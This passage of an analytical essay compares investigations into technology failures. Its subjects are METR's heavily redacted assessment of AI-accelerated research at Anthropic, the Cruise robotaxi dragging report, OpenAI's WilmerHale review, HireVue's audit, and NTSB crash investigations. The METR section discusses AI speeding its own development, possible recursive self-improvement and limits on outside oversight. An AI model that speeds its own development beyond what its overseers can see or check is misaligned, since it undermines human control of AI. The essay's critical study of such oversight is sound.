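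Part of the estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = growth rate after October 2025 / growth rate before October 2025.

Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was a fifth below Anthropic's normal pace because of an unusually slow stretch before October 2025, correcting for it would reduce the estimate to about 1.5.

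METR acknowledged this problem and others. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

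Access affected even this public part of the evidence. METR could include models Anthropic had never released, dating each by when most employees first got to use it. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With only the released models, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

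METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by helping human researchers, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration.

### What METR could not discuss

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. In the redaction summary at the top of the public version, METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It adds that it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. By contrast, the Hugging Face team could say that, apart from marked exceptions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

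The public version also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The main differences, as Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz describe them, are these:

| Subject | What METR could publish | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Progress so far | Growth in benchmark scores; interviews and informal staff polls | Key intermediate measures; estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method that get more from the same computing power) |
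| Bottlenecks | No evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months | Details of the bottlenecks it examined |
| Future models | A significant risk that progress could accelerate further | Anthropic's forecasts |

The redactions removed strong evidence but left some weak evidence. For instance, readers learn that staff who voted by emoji in Slack polls said Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Personal productivity is also a poor guide to how fast a company improves its models, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

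The bottleneck finding is probably the hardest to evaluate. It matters because an unnoticed bottleneck could end the acceleration, but it reports an absence, which readers can judge only if they know what was checked. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Anthropic's redactions hide most of the reasoning behind this finding, whereas readers of the Hugging Face report could follow how its findings had changed.

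METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Cotra's argument for publishing evidence is strongest in this situation.

There is some indirect reason to believe METR. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have persuaded initial sceptics. He infers that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but evidence with several plausible interpretations could also contain reasons for doubt.

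Besides the redactions, Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR altogether and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic cannot have been suppressing a finding, but the question was directly relevant because the company was calling on the industry to slow down.

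METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work.

### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, responded to the report the day it came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full post. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that METR had complete independence to form them. He acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that a precise account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might serve as a roadmap for other developers, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He said that Anthropic was still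 weighing the question and would publish its own analysis within weeks.

The roadmap argument is worth taking seriously, because if Anthropic has found a method that doubles the pace of research, describing it publicly would probably help competitors speed up. The argument is less convincing for some of what Anthropic removed. From an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, a rival could learn that progress is possible but not how to achieve it, although even that might persuade the rival to invest. The argument also fits Anthropic's commercial interests so closely that outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for commercial reasons.

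Brinsa objects that the public learned so little and so late. If models help to build their successors, the time between an advance inside the company and its disclosure is when outsiders could act on it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, as the journalist Kelsey Piper proposed.

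A subpoena would answer much of McCandlish's objection, because a committee could read the 100 pages in confidence without revealing them to competitors. A second evaluator with access similar to METR's could also read them in confidence. The risk of helping competitors is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but it doesn't justify leaving METR as the only outside body to have seen it.

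It is unclear how much METR could have published under the October terms. The categories of customer data, privileged advice and model architecture do not obviously cover forecasts or estimates of algorithmic progress. If the full list of categories is as narrow as Anthropic says, METR should have been able to publish much more. McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators, under which METR has yet to publish a major report. A report on the four break-ins could be the first real test of that arrangement.

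### The public and private versions of the August estimate

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements from August with what the company had written privately. The public risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed the work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

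Brinsa recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

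The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's honest best guess of 1.97, which is below 2. But a reader would naturally think the company was some way short of doubling its pace, when Anthropic considered it plausible that it had already done so. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's public wording was more definite than its own records, and nothing was marked as redacted, so only someone with both versions could notice the difference.

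The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the assessment, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

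Anthropic's right to redact non-public information also covered the private wording, but the company let METR publish the comparison. Readers learned of it almost twelve weeks after the public version came out.

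## Reports commissioned by the company: Cruise, OpenAI and HireVue

Most outside reports on corporate failures come from firms that, unlike METR, are paid by the company, and the company usually decides what to publish. Cruise, a robotaxi company, published almost all of its law firm's report on a 2023 accident. OpenAI published a short summary of a law firm's review of Sam Altman's dismissal. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, released an audit that people could read only on restrictive terms.

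### What Cruise told officials

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise, then mostly owned by General Motors (GM), spent the next day briefing officials. Its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, later reconstructed those briefings in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services.

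| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When Cruise gave them evidence of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit her, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately after impact | 24 October, in a blog post |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | The full 45-second video, which kept freezing | That afternoon, in a copy of the video; 3 November in writing |
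| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, with glitches, and the DMV recalled one that ended at the first stop | 13 October, when Cruise uploaded the video |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, without technical trouble | At the meeting |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered to show the video | 19 October, in a copy of the video |

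Cruise knew about the dragging before any of these meetings. An engineer posted about it at 3:45 a.m. in a channel with 77 employees, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. They decided not to correct what the company had told the press. Cruise's staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop, and several outlets published that claim. The public first learned otherwise on 6 October from Forbes, which had heard about the dragging from a local politician.

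Cruise planned to play the video for officials and wait for questions. Nobody pointed out the dragging to NHTSA or the DMV, even after the connection failed. Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written report within a day, covering events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, which ended with the collision. The ten-day report repeated that account and added that there were no updates. Only the third report, which Cruise revised after pressure from GM, disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward.

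The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day.

### How the law firm investigated

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, some more than once. It had unlimited access to the company's staff and records, and finished in three months. The published report quotes private messages between executives at length, including an employee's message that "our leaders have failed us."

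Quinn Emanuel did not interview any of the officials whom Cruise had briefed, explaining that its review was internal. This matters most where Cruise's account and the officials' accounts conflict. A Cruise employee said he had offered to show a CPUC analyst the video and she had declined, which she denied in a sworn statement. A second analyst also swore that Cruise had never offered her any footage (Dilgassa, 2023), but she had dealt with Cruise only over a later data request, so her statement does not settle what happened on the call. Quinn Emanuel found internal messages from October that supported the employee, written more than a month before the CPUC made the dispute public. Its preference for his account is reasonable on that evidence, but it had questioned only one of the two people on the call.

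It is less clear what the DMV saw. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer but could not establish which video he had played. One Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV that he had not played the full video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence indicated that he had, but accepted that the officials probably could not see the dragging. It added that the dispute did not matter, because Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging in words.

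Cruise's layoffs also left the investigators without some witnesses. Remote operators in Arizona had been monitoring the car, and according to an internal interview note, one of them said you could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of these operators only after Cruise had cut 24% of its workforce in December. One declined an interview and another did not reply. The firm also did not interview four contractors who had been at the scene. It considered the missing interviews inessential. They probably weren't needed to establish what Cruise's leaders knew by morning, because the messages establish that, but they might have helped show who knew on the night itself.

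The larger gap is in scope, as neither Quinn Emanuel nor the consultancy Exponent asked whether the cars should have been on the road. Cruise asked Quinn Emanuel about its dealings with officials and the press, and the firm left the safety of the cars to people with engineering expertise. Cruise hired Exponent's engineers to explain one crash, and their review excluded Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology. Quinn Emanuel records that on 3 October Cruise's engineers raised the question of grounding the fleet until they had a fix, and that the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. The firm describes this decision in two sentences and does not assess it.

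### What Exponent found and what Cruise removed

Exponent traced the dragging to a chain of errors. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. This made the car try to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it drove on, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. The software never detected that the car was dragging a person. The car stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

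Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Cruise left this clear and unflattering explanation in the report.

Cruise removed much of the evidence from the published version of Exponent's report. It blacked out two whole sections of the analysis, including their titles, each about seven pages long. They appear where readers would expect an account of how the software interpreted the collision and what it did next. Cruise also blacked out the versions of the car's hardware and software. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the redactions protected confidential business information, which is plausible for a company whose product was this software. But Exponent's page of limitations does not mention the redactions, and the report does not include a summary of them, so readers do not know whether Exponent thought anything important was missing.

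The missing analysis would help readers judge whether the car could have avoided hitting her. In announcing the report, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent was less definite and wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable". She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before contact, and Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking by then. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, so a car that recognized the first collision would have had about two seconds to respond. Exponent thought that even this might not have been enough, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. It also listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might end up in its lane as a contributing factor, which conflicts with Cruise's claim that the collision was unavoidable.

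### The finding on intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's failings on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also concluded that the evidence reviewed so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had sought to mislead regulators.

Its main argument was that concealing the dragging from the DMV would have made no sense, because Cruise had shown it to other agencies that talk to the DMV. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and had played it for city officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it. The DMV did learn of the dragging from another agency.

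This is a good argument against a coordinated plan, but a weaker one against the possibility that individual employees saw that an official had missed the dragging and chose to keep quiet. Quinn Emanuel gathered some evidence of that from interviewees, who had heard second-hand that someone at the DMV meeting was relieved afterwards and spoke of having "dodged a bullet". The firm correctly replied that relief after a meeting does not establish an intent to deceive beforehand, but that does not settle what people intended during the ten days Cruise then waited before giving the DMV the video. The firm criticised the failure to correct the record and attributed it mostly to disorganisation.

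San Francisco rejected the finding in SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024). The city objected to using its officials' meeting as evidence of Cruise's good faith. It wrote that the two reports, in the form available to it, were neither accurate nor complete, and urged the CPUC not to rely solely on a version of events that Cruise had commissioned. The city did not list the inaccuracies, apart from disputing criticism of its fire department. Its claim of inaccuracy is therefore hard to assess, but its point about reliance holds without those details.

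Another reason for caution is that the report's finding suited Cruise very well. It found that leaders had shown terrible judgement but that nobody had meant to deceive, and Fortune (2024) noted that Cruise had already got rid of the managers whom the report rebuked. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating when the report came out, and Cruise faced possible charges and needed its permits back. This does not make the finding wrong, and a firm that wanted only to please its client would have left out many of the messages.

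### What Cruise later admitted

Three authorities penalised Cruise in 2024. In June, the CPUC settled for the maximum penalty of $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. In September, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the one-day and ten-day reports. In November, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

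Only the criminal case bears on Quinn Emanuel's finding. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation" of the crash. Cruise admitted the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement, so prosecutors will not pursue it if Cruise meets its obligations for three years, including a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

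The two accounts agree closely on the facts. Prosecutors also found that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the whole video, that technical problems had cut off the part showing the dragging, and that Cruise had sent a copy that afternoon. In both accounts, Cruise left the dragging out of its two early written reports.

They are difficult to reconcile on intent, though there are ways to reduce the conflict. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence "to date" did not establish an intent to mislead, which is weaker than finding no such intent, and it was still reviewing documents. An intent to "influence" an investigation may also require less than an intent to deceive. And a company can be guilty based on its employees' combined knowledge, even if the paralegal who drafted the report knew nothing. NHTSA took this view of Cruise's knowledge, asserting that the company knew about the dragging when it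 filed.

A company may also admit a charge because a trial would be riskier. No court tested the evidence, and in their announcement the prosecutors did not identify anyone who held the intent. So the admission doesn't prove that Quinn Emanuel misjudged any particular employee. But someone who read only the January report would have had a milder view of Cruise's conduct than the one the company accepted ten months later.

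The January report contained evidence for a harsher view. Notes from a preparatory meeting on the morning after the crash gave the deputy general counsel's opinion that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". Cruise's policy required the same lawyer to approve the one-day report, and the paralegal sent her the draft half an hour after the NHTSA meeting ended. Another company lawyer, who had seen the video cut out at that meeting and expected NHTSA to ask about the missing part, suggested edits that changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian". Quinn Emanuel found no discussion of adding the dragging. Some at Cruise believed that the rule required them to describe only the collision, which Quinn Emanuel found hard to reconcile with the rule's plain words. Quinn Emanuel set out these facts in separate chapters and did not bring them together when it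 considered intent. They do not prove that either lawyer meant to deceive NHTSA, but they were the obvious evidence to examine on that question.

Under NHTSA's order, Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four of them to add necessary details about the driving system's part in the crash. The crashes were minor and happened at low speed, but the amendments suggest that Cruise had been leaving its software out of its crash reports before October 2023. The law firm could not have found this because its investigation was limited to one accident.

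Nobody else later investigated the whole affair publicly. The CPUC rejected calls for an independent inquiry, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). The report Cruise paid for remains the most detailed public account of what Cruise told officials.

### Legal privilege and the firm's clients

In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court ruled that legal privilege covers interviews between a company's lawyers and its employees in internal investigations, so the lawyers can withhold them from the government. The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee cannot stop it from handing over the interview notes, and the lawyers cannot publish them without its consent.

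Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a regulator can still demand the crash video or question the engineer. Hiring a consultant through a law firm also does not always make the consultant's report privileged. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, although lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have obtained much the same report anyway for business reasons.

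A law firm's duty to its client affects an investigation even before publication is considered. The firm has to consider how each sentence might be used against the client in court. It must keep what it learns confidential unless the client agrees to release it, so it can't go to the press if the client decides not to publish the report. The firm can still reach harsh conclusions, and a client that wants to regain a regulator's trust may need them.

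Quinn Emanuel had three clients: Cruise, a GM holding company for Cruise, and GM's own holding company. Every page of its report carries a notice of privilege. When Cruise released the report, it waived privilege for the report and for its in-house lawyers' communications from 2 October to 3 November about the accident. It kept privilege over communications with GM, consultants and outside law firms, including Quinn Emanuel.

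Readers therefore have the conclusions but not the interview notes, the drafts or the advice that the firm gave orally to the two companies' boards during the investigation. The waiver also excludes Cruise's privileged communications with GM. The report presents GM mainly as the parent company that urged Cruise to correct its account to NHTSA, and a footnote states that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. Both points may be true, but GM was a client of the firm that made them, and the excluded communications could confirm or complicate them.

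Cruise told regulators in a letter that its board had decided to publish the report "in full transparency". By then Cruise had little choice. On 12 January the California Public Utilities Commission (2024) had refused to send the dispute to mediation, and the judge had ordered Cruise to file the report with its settlement proposal by the end of the month and to produce a witness who knew about the report. Cruise published it a few days early, and the order does not seem to have required the company to waive privilege over its lawyers' messages. Still, the best-known case of a company publishing its lawyers' findings was partly the result of a regulator's order.

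### What a paid investigation does well

The Cruise report came out eight months before NHTSA's order and almost ten months before the criminal settlement. Public bodies that investigate crashes often take even longer. A company deciding whom to dismiss and what to fix may find a good report after three months more useful than a better one after eighteen.

Access is the other great advantage of commissioned reports. According to Local News Matters, Cruise said it had asked Quinn Emanuel to reach independent conclusions and given it "unfettered access" to documents and employees. The length of the report and the private messages in it make that believable. Quinn Emanuel could trace what Cruise's executives did almost minute by minute, while Greenblatt and the two METR researchers had six days at OpenAI and few records of what its managers had decided. The firm could also read the messages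 of Cruise's own lawyers, which a public investigator would normally have trouble getting even with a subpoena, because only the client can waive privilege.

People may also speak more candidly when they expect their words to stay inside the company, although some will be less candid with lawyers who report to their employer. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating thoroughly, publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents. Such credit gives companies a reason to investigate themselves properly, but it helps them most when prosecutors are already involved, which they seldom are after an AI failure.

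These advantages reach the public only if the company publishes.

### OpenAI and the WilmerHale review

OpenAI's case was a failure of governance rather than a malfunction of an AI system. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

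In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or security. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The announcement gave no examples of that conduct, so readers could not judge whether it justified his dismissal.

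The announcement said that WilmerHale had briefed the two directors but did not mention a written report. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that there was none and that the firm had delivered its findings orally. If so, OpenAI withheld no document, and there is none for a court or a later board to obtain. A judge could order Cruise to file its report because the findings were in writing.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave details in a 2024 interview that the summary had left out. She said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing the review's conclusion that safety concerns had not driven the decision. Both statements could be true, because a board can stop trusting what a chief executive tells it about safety without believing that a product is dangerous. The summary is too short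 to show whether WilmerHale considered this difference, and outsiders could not read the findings Taylor relied on.

In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever also testified that much of his evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati. His testimony indicates that the complaints were far more specific than "a breakdown in trust" suggests, but it also supports the summary's statement that the old board acted on them without a full inquiry.

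### HireVue and the ORCAA audit

HireVue sold software that scored recorded job interviews, and critics had attacked the company for analysing applicants' faces. It hired ORCAA, an algorithm-auditing consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced the audit's result in January 2021. The press release quoted the audit's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue announced at the same time that it had stopped using facial analysis.

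The audit was much narrower than that. ORCAA had examined only HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote that it did not support a conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit had not examined the facial analysis, or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had also objected to. Nor did it cover custom assessments for hiring experienced staff, though an employer using one could easily have thought from the press release that it did.

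ORCAA may have done careful work on the question it was given. "As advertised" is a modest standard, since it depends on what the company had promised. The problem was that HireVue used the phrase in a press release about its products in general, while readers had to accept its terms before they could open the report and see the audit's limits. Those terms restricted what readers could do with the report, which made it harder for critics to quote the passages that would have corrected the impression the press release gave. New York City later required employers to publish summaries of bias audits for some hiring tools, but a summary would have solved this problem only if it also stated which product and which applicants the auditor had examined.

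## Crash investigations by public bodies: Uber, Tesla and the NTSB

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, learned of the crash the next day, sent its own staff, and published its conclusions 20 months later. Uber had no say in who investigated the crash or whether the conclusions were published. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected road crashes. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them.

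The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allows NTSB investigators to enter accident sites, copy records, remove evidence and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can also issue subpoenas, which federal courts enforce. The board can fine people who break certain rules, but the maximum in 2022 was $1,850, so a large company has much more to fear from a court order. Witnesses may bring one representative to an interview. The representative may be a lawyer but may not argue for the employer's interests, so the company lawyer in the Marlet example could not have protected Marlet that way.

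### How a company takes part

The board still needs the manufacturer's help, because the manufacturer usually understands the machine best. Under the board's party system, the investigator in charge invites organisations to join as parties if their staff or products were involved and they can supply technical experts, but no company has a right to a place. The board excludes insurers, people who represent claimants, and anyone in a legal job. Under its guidance (NTSB, 2024), it also keeps the parties' press staff out of the daily progress meetings.

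Each representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, accepting that parties may not withhold relevant information and must follow the board's instructions. The representatives then join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. Each group collects facts on one subject, such as the car's software, and its members sign the notes, adding any objections. The investigator drafts a factual report and sends it to the group for comment, but does not need the group's agreement.

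The companies take part directly only in establishing the facts. NTSB staff write the analysis, and the board's members decide whether to adopt it. A party may submit its own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations, with copies to the other parties. A company that disagrees with the NTSB's likely conclusions has to argue its case in this separate document, under its own name. OpenAI, by contrast, commented on drafts that contained the Hugging Face investigators' conclusions.

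The agreement also requires a party that reviews its own conduct after an accident to tell the board and hand over the findings, even if they contain privileged information. The board then decides whether it needs to make that information public. Uber carried out an internal review and commissioned an outside one, and the board published descriptions of both.

Companies can mark pages that contain trade secrets. The NTSB may still publish this material if it is necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but it must first give the company a chance to comment and at least ten days' notice. METR had no such right to publish when Anthropic redacted its November assessment.

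### What the board found in Tempe

Uber, Volvo, which had built the car, and Arizona's transport department were all parties to the Tempe investigation. Uber supplied data from the car's 39 minutes on public roads and, when investigators asked, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses these to reconstruct the last seconds:

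| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times |
| 2.6 | 45 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around it |
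| 1.2 | 43 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alarm and began to plan a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged when the operator took the steering wheel |

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

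Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the software would not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact. It relied on the human operator to step in but did not alert her when the pause began.

The board published the braking limits, so a reader can estimate what the pause cost. Uber's software let deceleration build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking that builds up at a rate j for t seconds reduces a car's speed by

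½jt².

If the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have lost 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. Removing the pause before braking alone would have made little difference. Uber later raised its limit on the rate of increase in braking to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit, braking would have reached its maximum of 7 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds, and the car would have slowed to about 27 mph over the same 1.2 seconds. The software's failure to recognise the danger earlier mattered more than the pause.

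Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. The two companies said that the systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on how to prioritise braking commands, and both systems could then run together.

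The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. Uber's data showed no use of the tablet at that time, and records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The board then asked why Uber had depended so heavily on one person's attention. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed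 video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to deal with operators' complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The board therefore criticized Uber and Arizona even though both were parties to the investigation. But the order of these findings is questionable, because the board itself called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and anyone who reads only the first sentence will learn about the operator's phone and nothing about Uber. Vice-chairman Bruce Landsberg added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable".

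### The docket and what readers could check

The NTSB released more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents two weeks before its board met to decide the cause of the crash, according to Fortune (2019). Readers can use this public file, called the docket, to compare the board's conclusions with the evidence and to find small corrections. For example, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* in the docket counts ten cameras but lists eleven, and the final report gives eleven.

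The docket also names the people in each working group. The vehicle automation group consisted of its NTSB chairman, Noah Zych of Uber and Jan Ivarsson of Volvo. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, which covers Uber's safety culture, lists Zych as a group member and as the self-driving division's head of system safety. Someone in that job would know where to find the relevant policies but would also have an interest in how the report described them. The board's criticism suggests that Uber did not sway the board, though outsiders cannot tell whether an entirely independent group would have found more.

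Volvo's participation in the investigation gave the NTSB a partial check on Uber's data. Volvo's factory-installed recorders confirmed the car's movements but could not confirm when Uber's software had detected Herzberg or how it had classified her, so the most important figures in the report come from the company under investigation. The board could have subpoenaed more data, but it would still have needed help to interpret a system that only Uber fully understood.

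Volvo and Uber also supplied simulations that reflected well on their products. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and varied Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. With Volvo's braking system on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. The board said who had run each simulation, which allows readers to discount the results. In its formal findings, the board blamed only Uber for switching off Volvo's system, although Volvo had made this possible.

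### Tesla's removal from an investigation

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Tesla joined the NTSB's investigation as a party but blamed driver error in a blog post on 30 March and in a later statement, according to Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe*.

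Tesla had already broken the rules once by releasing crash data, so the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, explained them to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, by phone on 6 April. Musk replied that Tesla wished to remain a party, according to the board's later letter to him (NTSB, 2018). Tesla issued another statement on about 10 April without consulting the board. The next day, Sumwalt told Musk that Tesla was no longer a party because the statement was incomplete, contained analysis and speculated about the cause. Such a removal was rare, according to KTVU's *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party to fatal Mountain View*.

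Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. It accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety, and of releasing incomplete information while telling Tesla to keep quiet. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla had withdrawn to pre-empt its removal. The board's letter does not mention a withdrawal.

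Tesla reasonably complained about how long parties must stay silent during an investigation, which can take two years. In that time, a company may lose customers over claims it believes are false. The NTSB lets parties share urgent safety information with permission, but this does not help a company defend its reputation.

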